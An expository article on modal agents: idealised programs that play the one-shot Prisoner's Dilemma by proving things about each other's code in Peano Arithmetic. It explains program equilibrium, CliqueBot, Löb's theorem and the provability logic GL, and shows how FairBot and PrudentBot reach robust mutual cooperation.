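# Modal agents: programs that decide by proving things about one another, and what they have shown in decision theory

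## What problem were modal agents built to solve, and what logic do they use?

A modal agent is an idealised computer program that plays a game by reading the other player's program and choosing its move according to what a formal theory of arithmetic proves about that program. The name comes from modal logic, which adds operators such as "necessarily" to ordinary propositional logic; for modal agents the operator means "provably". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, introduced these agents to show that two programs can cooperate in a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma even if different people wrote them in different ways, and though neither would cooperate with a program that defects. The project began at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held in Berkeley, California, in April 2013. It applied results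 about what arithmetic can prove about its own proofs, most of them from between 1931 and 1976, to an old dispute about whether rational players should ever cooperate in that game.

### The game and the case for defecting

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). The payoffs are as follows, with Row's first in each cell.

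| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting gives Row one more point whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. If both players defect, each gets 0. Neither could do better by changing only their own move, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the game's only one. Yet both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2. The usual remedy is reciprocity, but it is unavailable in the one-shot game because there is no later round in which to punish a defector.

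The exact payoffs matter little. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game by the order of the payoffs: a lone defector gets the most, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors, and finally a lone cooperator.

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating anyway. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) retells his argument that two fully rational players with the same information will make the same choice, just as two good students doing the same sum will get the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2 points, and mutual defection, which gives each 0, so a rational player should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this way of thinking "superrationality". It is contentious because my resemblance to you does not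 obviously let my choice influence yours. If your move is already settled, I still gain a point by defecting.

The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million pounds in a closed box only if it foresaw that the chooser would take that box and leave a second, less valuable one. The money is already there or not, and either way taking both boxes yields more, yet the people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because it judges an act by its effects, while evidential decision theory judges an act by what it indicates and so recommends taking one. Barasz and colleagues were inspired by attempts to find a third theory, and they regard a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code as an analogue of Newcomb's problem.

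### Letting programs play

Howard proposed setting aside free will and backward causation and studying a model in which programs replace people. Ken Binmore had suggested that players might know each other's algorithms, and imagined them with their Gödel numbers (numerical codes for their programs) written on their foreheads. He still thought cooperation was irrational. Preston McAfee had independently reached Howard's main result in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered as his own article was going to press.

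In the resulting *program game*, each player writes and submits a program. A computer gives each program the text of the other as input, and each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The players then receive the payoffs in the table. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, with formalising it further. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

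A(B) denotes the move that program A makes on reading program B. A pair of programs (A, B) is a *program equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the strategies are programs, meaning that neither program's author could earn more by replacing it while the other program stays the same. The definition assumes that every admissible program halts on every admissible opponent, since otherwise some pairs would have no payoff.

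The dominance argument fails in this larger game because it compares two moves while holding the opponent's move fixed. An author who swaps one program for another also changes the text that the opponent reads, and the opponent may respond to the change. In Howard's example, a program on a fast computer works out what a slower opponent will do and then does the same. If the slow program's author knows this, the author gets 2 by making it cooperate and 0 by making it defect. This is Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor relies on source code rather than clairvoyance.

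Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Two copies of DefectBot, the program that always defects, form one because no program earns more than 0 against DefectBot. The question is which other pairs of programs form equilibria.

### CliqueBot

The earliest answer, the one that Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz all gave, is a program that Barasz and colleagues named CliqueBot:

> If the opponent's source code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

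Two CliqueBots with the same text cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program instead, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets 0 at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation as its outcome. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, and they cooperate back.

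Howard also considered how such programs would fare in a population. In a tournament where five copies of CliqueBot and five of DefectBot all play one another once, the payoffs above give each DefectBot a total of 0. Each CliqueBot gets 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 0 from each DefectBot, for a total of 8.

A program can contain its own text for comparison, using a technique programmers call quining. Howard avoids an endless nesting of copies by writing the program in two halves. The first half holds the instructions, and the second holds the same instructions as quoted data. To recognise a twin, the program checks that the opponent's first half matches this data and that the opponent's second half is the same data in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines as data, and a line reading END. More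 generally, Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can be written so that it has access to its own source code.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Adding or rewording a comment in one of the two copies doesn't change what the computer executes, but the files no longer match, so both programs defect and each author gets 0. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces would do the same, and remarked that hostility between groups with minute differences "is scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues foresaw "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

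Some repairs help a little. An author can give CliqueBot a list of approved texts. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for this game, so that otherwise different programs could share a "gene" for playing it. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, defined a "kinship-recognizing program" that accepts a class of similar programs. In every version, somebody has to decide beforehand which programs to accept, and the program still cannot determine from an unfamiliar text whether it belongs to a cooperator.

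### Why simulation does not settle it

If two programs each try to predict the other in the obvious way, by running it, they can get stuck in an endless loop. Suppose program A simulates B's play against A and copies the result, and B does the same with A. Computing A(B), which is A's move against B, requires first computing B(A), which in turn requires computing A(B). The computation never finishes, so neither program makes a move, even though both are ready to reciprocate.

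A time limit ensures that a program stops, but a program that runs out of time must fall back on some default move, and only the one with the larger time allowance can count on finishing its prediction. Howard saw that this leads to a hierarchy of programs with no top, in which each program can predict the ones below it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that randomised simulators escape the regress by having a small probability of acting without simulating. Van der Hoek and colleagues instead looked for fixed points, which are assignments of moves that satisfy every program's conditions at once. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting pairs of programs have several fixed points or none, so the method does not amount to an algorithm.

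Modal agents use proofs to predict what their opponents will do. A mathematician can often prove what a program will output without running it, just as one can prove that a loop ends for every input without trying the inputs. A program called FairBot therefore searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. Provability logic is used to work out whether two FairBots find their proofs or both fail.

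### How arithmetic can describe programs and proofs

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard axiomatic theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms concern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. PA has no axioms about programs or proofs, so both have to be encoded as numbers.

Every sentence of arithmetic is a finite string of symbols, and a fixed coding scheme assigns each string a number, called its Gödel number. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so it has a number too. A computer can check whether a given sequence is a proof of a given sentence, and the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that any computable relation can be represented by a formula of arithmetic. So there is a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the number of a PA proof of the sentence with number y. The formula "there is an x such that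 Prf(x, y)" then holds exactly when the sentence with number y is provable in PA.

The *box* abbreviates this formula. For any sentence φ, □φ is the arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a PA proof of φ. Although φ appears in the notation, the arithmetical sentence contains the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself.

Running a program on an input is a computation, so "program X outputs C on reading program Y" also translates into a sentence about numbers. Barasz and colleagues write this sentence as [X(Y) = C]. For purposes of proof, they treat an agent as a formula of PA with one gap for the opponent's Gödel number. The agent cooperates if the completed sentence is true and defects if it is false.

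Arithmetic also allows self-reference, through the *diagonal lemma*, which is the counterpart of Howard's two-part program. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that PA proves that B holds if and only if C holds of B's Gödel number. A formula that defines an agent can therefore refer to that agent.

We need to distinguish three claims about a sentence φ. The first is that φ is *true*, which means that the natural numbers are as φ describes. The second is that PA proves φ, written PA ⊢ φ, which means that a finite proof of φ exists in PA. We make this claim from outside PA. The third, □φ, expresses the second claim in the language of arithmetic, so it can appear as a line in a PA proof.

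The sentence □φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ. If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, then □φ → φ is true for every φ. Nearly every mathematician accepts that PA is sound, and the theory of modal agents assumes it. The converse, φ → □φ, is false for some φ, because some truths of arithmetic have no proof in PA. Even though □φ → φ is true for every φ, PA does not always prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ.

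### The logic GL

Much of what PA proves about provability depends only on how the boxes and the connectives fit together. Gödel-Löb provability logic, or GL, isolates that part. Its formulas consist of propositional variables, the symbol ⊥ for a contradiction, the usual connectives and the box. Its axioms are all formulas with the form of a propositional tautology, together with every instance of these two schemes:

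- Distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A

The logic has two rules of inference. *Modus ponens* allows inferring B from A and A → B. *Necessitation* allows inferring □A from A, but only when A is a theorem.

Distribution holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. Necessitation holds because a proof of A is a finite object, and PA can verify by calculation that it is a proof. Necessitation applies only to theorems, and GL has no axiom A → □A, which would mean that every truth has a proof.

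The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that a further principle, □A → □□A, follows from the axioms. In the proof, B stands for A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, the formula A → (□B → B) is a theorem. Necessitation and distribution then give □A → □(□B → B), and Löb's axiom gives □A → □B. Because B contains □A, □B implies □□A.

This logic lacks the axiom □A → A, which holds in modal logics where the box means "necessarily" or "someone knows that". Adding the axiom here would make the logic inconsistent. Its instance □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, so necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and modus ponens with □⊥ → ⊥ would give ⊥.

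Replacing the variables of a modal formula with sentences of arithmetic, and reading the box as provability in PA, turns the formula into a sentence of arithmetic. If GL proves the formula, PA proves every sentence produced this way. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that GL proves the formula if PA proves all of those sentences. An algorithm can decide whether GL proves any given formula, but no algorithm can do this for PA as a whole. *A primer on provability logic* points out that the correspondence lets one move between GL and PA and argue in whichever is easier.

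### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability. Gödel had already shown that PA, if consistent, cannot prove a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability. Henkin's sentence is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not, and both possibilities seem coherent. Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 with a more general result.

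**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Henkin's sentence satisfies the condition by construction, so PA proves it. The theorem also severely limits what PA can prove about its own reliability, since PA proves "if φ is provable then φ" only for those φ that it proves anyway.

The proof resembles a well-known paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists, because S states that he exists if S is true. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what S states. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic, which has no formula for truth. Arithmetic does have a formula for provability, and the argument becomes sound when "provable" replaces "true" and an extra premise is added.

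That premise is PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Informally, ψ means "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one direction of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distribution from line 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, the principle derived above.
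6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the premise □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from line 7 and the other direction of the equivalence.
9. □ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any φ. The premise is used only at line 7, to remove the box from φ. Line 5 uses a principle that the derivation in GL obtained from Löb's axiom. This is not circular, because the principle can also be proved for PA directly, without Löb's theorem. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that the direct proof formalises the argument for necessitation within PA itself, which takes about a dozen pages.

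This theorem also appears outside research on program games. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced an introduction to the subject by Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the 2014 paper. According to the announcement, so many of the institute's papers cite the theorem because it exhibits the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. A program is in the same position when it reasons about an opponent that is reasoning about it.

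### Gödel's second theorem and the tower above PA

The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. In propositional logic ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the premise of Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would therefore prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

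An agent that acts on proofs cooperates when it finds a proof and defects when there is none to find. Predicting a defection therefore requires proving that some sentence has no proof, and PA never proves this about any sentence. A contradiction implies everything, so PA ⊢ □⊥ → □φ for every φ. A PA proof of ¬□φ would thus give a PA proof of ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

For example, PA easily proves that DefectBot defects against any program X. PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates with X, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists. This is because PA can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the false one that DefectBot cooperates.

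The remedy is to assume explicitly that PA is consistent, which PA+1 does by adding the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA. The argument about DefectBot then works in PA+1. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, a PA proof that it cooperates would produce a contradiction in PA, which the new axiom rules out. Barasz and colleagues call this difference between PA and PA+1 "essential".

One extra axiom is not always enough, because an agent may itself search for proofs in PA+1. Suppose it searches PA+1 for a proof of some φ that PA refutes. The search fails, but proving that it fails requires the consistency of PA+1, which, by Gödel's theorem, PA+1 cannot prove. A further theory, PA+2, therefore adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. In general, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent.

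The same notation can describe the whole tower. PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves φ from the assumption ¬□⊥, so □(¬□⊥ → φ) expresses that PA+1 proves φ. When φ is ⊥, this simplifies to □□⊥, the statement that PA+1 is inconsistent. The axiom that takes PA+1 to PA+2 is therefore ¬□□⊥, and the next is ¬□□□⊥, with one more box at each level. If PA is sound, so is every theory in the tower, since each new axiom states the consistency of a theory that proves only truths.

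## How can two programs that each wait for a proof end up cooperating?

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. In symbols, with FB for FairBot:

> [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

PA proves this equivalence for every X, because it only restates FairBot's definition. The definition mentions FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma permits.

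No real computer could run FairBot in this form. There are infinitely many proofs, so if none showed that X cooperates, a program checking them one by one would search forever and never defect. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) therefore gives its agents an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence has a proof. A FairBot with a limit on proof length needs no oracle, but its behaviour is harder to analyse.

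FairBot is unexploitable if PA proves only truths. It cooperates with X only when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and in that case X does cooperate. For example, "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is false, so PA can't prove it, and both programs defect.

### A FairBot against its own copy

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if PA proves that the other cooperates. Such a proof might seem to require showing that the other program finds its own proof, which depends on the first program's proof, and so on forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that most computer science graduate students expect two copies of a length-limited FairBot to defect, even after a few minutes of discussion. Most often, they expect the proof search to fail as a runaway recursion does.

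In fact the copies cooperate, and the proof takes three steps. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If PA proves φ, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot, by FairBot's definition.
2. PA proves the implication in step 1, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.

FairBot therefore has the proof it needs and cooperates. Its rule supplies the implication that Löb's theorem requires, because FairBot does what φ describes if there is a proof of φ.

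The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence equivalent to "if PA proves this sentence, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot", without tracing one program's proof search through the other's.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, who posed two puzzles in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). In the easier one, a program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and returns 0 if its search fails. The program does return 1 if the search is long enough. This is Henkin's question about a sentence equivalent to its own provability, recast as a program. In the harder puzzle, two programs each search for a proof that they return the same value.

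Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) applied the rule from the harder puzzle to the Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate if there is a proof that both programs make the same move. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this rule is equivalent to FairBot's, although it looks more lenient because two defectors also make the same move. If p stands for "the program cooperates with X" and q for "X cooperates with the program", Slepnev's rule is p ↔ □(p ↔ q) and FairBot's is p ↔ □q.

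Suppose that p holds under Slepnev's rule. Then PA proves p ↔ q. PA also proves p, because it can verify that this proof exists. It therefore proves q, so p → □q. Conversely, suppose that PA proves q. Within PA, p ↔ q is then equivalent to p, so the rule reduces to p ↔ □p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p, and hence p ↔ q, so the program cooperates. This gives □q → p. PA can carry out both halves of the argument, so it proves that a program following Slepnev's rule also satisfies FairBot's.

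### Two FairBots written by different people

So far the two programs have been identical, as CliqueBot also requires. Now let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be separate implementations, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues call the following argument a "Löbian circle". PA proves each line:

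1. □B → A, from FairBot₁'s definition.
2. □A → B, from FairBot₂'s definition.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each half.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs cooperate, even if their source code differs. The argument only requires that PA prove lines 1 and 2, which it can do for any correct implementation of FairBot, whatever its comments or variable names.

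This robustness is surprisingly tricky to define. Slepnev noticed that CliqueBot passes a test that only requires cooperation to survive "minor" changes, meaning changes that leave a program's move against every opponent the same. Adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot makes that copy defect against the other, so the change doesn't count as minor. Slepnev instead defined a class of programs by two conditions. First, a member never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Second, a fixed theory has a short proof that the member cooperates whenever the theory proves, within a larger length limit, that the member and its opponent make the same move. Any two programs in the class cooperate with each other.

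A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. Each author gets 2, and the only higher payoff is 3, for defecting against a cooperator. Neither author can get 3 by switching to another program, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

### Why the programs do not both defect

Mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. If neither FairBot has a proof that the other cooperates, both defect, and each appears to have followed its rule. If the box meant "it is true that" instead of "PA proves that", the definitions would require only that the two programs make the same move, whether that is cooperating or defecting.

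The difference is that FairBot cooperates when a proof exists and defects when none does. To prove mutual defection by the same circular argument, PA would need the implication

> □(¬A ∧ ¬B) → (¬A ∧ ¬B).

Suppose that PA proves that both programs defect. FairBot₁ defects only if PA has no proof of B. Since PA proves ¬B, a proof of B would make PA inconsistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out such a proof, and the argument stops. PA+1 proves the implication, but Löb's theorem still doesn't apply, because the theory that proves the implication must be the same one that the box refers to, and here the box refers to PA.

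If FairBot's rule is reversed, two copies of the program defect against each other. The reversed program defects if PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Let δ be the sentence "this program defects against its copy". The definition gives □δ → δ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves δ. Both copies therefore defect and get 0, even though cooperation is their default move. Critch, Dennis and Russell prove this for a version with limited proof length, and Duclaux and colleagues have confirmed it with a computer-checked proof. Under either rule, the copies make the move that requires a proof.

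### FairBots that use different theories

The programs can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues state that it is enough that Löb's theorem holds for some theory S, that both programs' theories prove everything S proves, and that S proves they do.

Suppose FairBot₁ searches for proofs in a theory T₁ and FairBot₂ in a theory T₂, each of which is PA plus an extra axiom. PA can then serve as S. Let □₁ and □₂ stand for provability in T₁ and T₂, so that FairBot₁'s rule is A ↔ □₁B and FairBot₂'s is B ↔ □₂A. If PA proves A ∧ B, then T₁ proves B and T₂ proves A, because both theories contain PA, and so both programs cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B as before.

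This works even if T₁ and T₂ contradict each other. One FairBot might use PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent. The second axiom is false, but adding it to PA doesn't produce a contradiction, because PA can't refute it. Both theories include PA, so both contain the PA proof that these FairBots cooperate.

However, the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent always defects, but the theory with the false axiom proves that it cooperates. This FairBot therefore cooperates and gets −1, while its opponent gets 3. FairBots need only enough shared mathematics to cooperate with each other, but to be safe from defectors, a program must also use a theory that proves no falsehoods about its opponents.

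### FairBot's cost and PrudentBot's remedy

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so PA easily proves that it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 2 points, though it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this lost point as a flaw in FairBot. Before asking whether a program should exploit CooperateBot, we can ask whether any program can do so while still cooperating with FairBot.

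An early candidate named Masquerade came close, but it failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. Barasz and colleagues found a better one only after two of them had written software to calculate how such agents play one another. They named it PrudentBot. It cooperates with X if both of these checks succeed, and otherwise defects:

- **Cooperation check:** PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
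- **DefectBot check:** PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The DefectBot check is meant to screen out programs that cooperate whatever their opponent does. DefectBot never returns cooperation, so a program that cooperates with it is not making its cooperation conditional on getting cooperation back. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the whole rule is

> [PB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D]).

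The part after ∧ states that PA+1 proves the defection.

**PrudentBot is unexploitable.** It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. So if PA proves only truths, any opponent that PrudentBot cooperates with also cooperates. The DefectBot check can only make PrudentBot defect in more cases, so it can't weaken this guarantee.

**PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the sentence "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is false. If PA+1 is sound, it doesn't prove that sentence. The DefectBot check therefore fails, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3.

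**PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate.** FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot. PA+1 proves that PA has no such proof, so it also proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot thus passes the DefectBot check. PA can verify that it passes, because the PA+1 proof is a finite object. This leaves only the cooperation check, and PA proves

> [PB(FB) = C] ↔ □[FB(PB) = C]

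and

> [FB(PB) = C] ↔ □[PB(FB) = C].

These are the same conditions as for two FairBots, so the Löbian circle shows that both programs cooperate.

**PrudentBot cooperates with itself.** PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot. PA+1 rules out such a proof in the same way as for FairBot, so PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot check. PA can prove that the check is passed, so it also proves [PB(PB) = C] ↔ □[PB(PB) = C]. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

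### Why the DefectBot check needs PA+1

Suppose that PrudentBot ran both checks in PA. To cooperate with FairBot, it would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA never proves that a sentence has no PA proof. So FairBot would fail the check, and the modified PrudentBot would defect against it. The modified PrudentBot would also defect against a copy of itself, because PA can't prove that the copy fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

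Running both checks in PA+1 doesn't help either. The modified program would then defect against DefectBot because a search in PA+1 fails, but PA+1 can't prove that such a search fails. So the program can cooperate with itself only if the DefectBot check uses a stronger theory than the cooperation check.

Barasz and colleagues note that running PrudentBot's DefectBot check in a theory stronger than PA+1 lets it cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. One such program is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, so the proof exists in PA+2 and not in PA+1. The standard PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot. The FairBot finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects as well, and each gets 0. If PrudentBot ran its DefectBot check in PA+2, both would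 cooperate.

The same opponent is a counterexample to the claim in Arbital's encyclopedia article on these agents, *Modal combat*, that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot. The original FairBot gets 2 by cooperating with the FairBot that searches in PA+1, whereas the standard PrudentBot gets 0 against it. PrudentBot still does at least as well as FairBot against each of the four programs introduced so far.

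The table shows the outcome of every match between those four. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the row program's move and payoff listed first. The last column is the row program's total payoff from playing each of the four once, including a copy of itself. PrudentBot's total is one point higher than FairBot's because it defects against CooperateBot.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Row's total |
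|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (−1, 3) | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (−1, 3) | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | D, C (3, −1) | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) | 3 |
| **FairBot** | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) | 6 |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C (3, −1) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) | 7 |

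## What is a modal agent, and how is a match between two of them computed?

So far every match has needed its own proof, but one routine calculation can replace all of these proofs. This is possible because FairBot and PrudentBot each choose a move based only on what certain theories can prove about the opponent's moves, and a formula of provability logic can express any such rule.

### The definition

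Barasz and colleagues define a *modal agent of rank k* by means of a formula and a list. The list contains finitely many modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank lower than k, and it may be empty. The formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) must be *fully modalized*, meaning that every variable in it stands inside a box. An agent X is then a modal agent of rank k if PA proves, for every agent Z,

> [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

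X chooses its move against Z based on what PA can prove about Z's moves against X and against a fixed list of simpler agents. X can respond to the existence of a PA proof that Z cooperates, but not to the cooperation itself.

An agent of rank 0 has an empty list, so it considers only how its opponent plays against it. The agents on a list must have lower rank than the agent being defined, so that definitions cannot be circular. Barasz and colleagues compare this restriction to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which sorts mathematical objects into levels to block paradoxes of self-reference.

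The formulas below define the four agents introduced so far. The variable p stands for "the opponent cooperates with this agent" and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". The symbol ⊤ stands for a formula that is always true.

| Agent | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

PrudentBot has rank 1 because its rule mentions DefectBot, which has rank 0. Rank doesn't depend on how deeply the boxes are nested. An agent with the formula □□□p has rank 0, even though its boxes are nested more deeply than PrudentBot's. Arbital uses "rank" for both this measure and nesting depth within a single article. It also prints PrudentBot's formula as □[p ∧ ¬□⊥ → ¬q], without the brackets needed around ¬□⊥ → ¬q. By the usual convention ∧ takes precedence over →, so the printed rule would cooperate with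 DefectBot, because p is false in that match and the implication is trivially provable.

Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent still counts as modal if its formula also refers, inside boxes, to its own move or to the moves of the simpler agents on its list. For example, Slepnev's rule is modal even though it looks for a proof that both programs make the same move.

A modal formula cannot, however, express "for every agent". One might want a program that cooperates only with opponents that are provably unexploitable, but being unexploitable is a claim about all possible opponents, and a modal agent's formula can cover only a fixed, finite list of them. Barasz and colleagues left agents with such quantifiers as an open problem.

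### Why two formulas determine one outcome

The boxes in the definition are essential, because without them a match can have more than one possible outcome, or none. For example, a program called Mirror might make whatever move its opponent actually makes. If two Mirrors play each other, their rules require only that the moves match, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them. If Mirror plays Contrary, a program that makes the opposite of its opponent's move, no pair of moves satisfies both rules.

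Two theorems about GL show that neither problem arises for rules that put the variables inside boxes. Barasz and colleagues take both theorems from a 1996 introduction to provability logic by Per Lindström.

**Modal fixed point theorem.** Suppose that every occurrence of p in φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) is inside a box. Then there is a formula ψ(q₁, …, qₙ), which does not contain p, such that

> GL ⊢ ψ(q₁, …, qₙ) ↔ φ(ψ(q₁, …, qₙ), q₁, …, qₙ).

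The formula ψ solves the equation p ↔ φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ). For example, p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤, which answers Henkin's question. The equation p ↔ ¬□p describes Gödel's sentence, which asserts its own unprovability, and its solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. An algorithm can find a solution for any such φ. According to *A primer on provability logic*, the theorem also holds for systems of equations with several unknowns, which can be solved by eliminating the unknowns one at a time.

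**Uniqueness theorem.** Write ⊡A for A ∧ □A. Under the same condition on φ,

> GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ)) ∧ ⊡(p′ ↔ φ(p′, q₁, …, qₙ)) → (p ↔ p′).

So any two solutions are equivalent. The theorem also applies to arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences each satisfy the same equation of this kind, it also proves them equivalent. This holds for any sentences of arithmetic, including those about programs not written as modal formulas.

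To apply the theorems to a match between modal agents X and Y, we substitute Y's formula into X's. X's formula expresses [X(Y) = C] in terms of Y's moves against X and against the agents on X's list. Y's formula likewise expresses [Y(X) = C] in terms of X's moves against Y and against the agents on Y's list. The substitution gives an equation in which [X(Y) = C] appears on both sides, and on the right it is always inside a box.

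The equation may also refer to side matches, in which X or Y plays an agent from the other's list. Each side match replaces one of the two main players with an agent of lower rank, so the sum of the two ranks falls and the process ends after finitely many steps. When PrudentBot plays FairBot, for instance, the only side match is FairBot against DefectBot.

After solving the side matches, one can apply the fixed point theorem to the main equation. The solution is a *closed* formula, which has no variables and is built only from ⊥, the connectives and the box. By uniqueness, PA proves that this formula is equivalent to [X(Y) = C].

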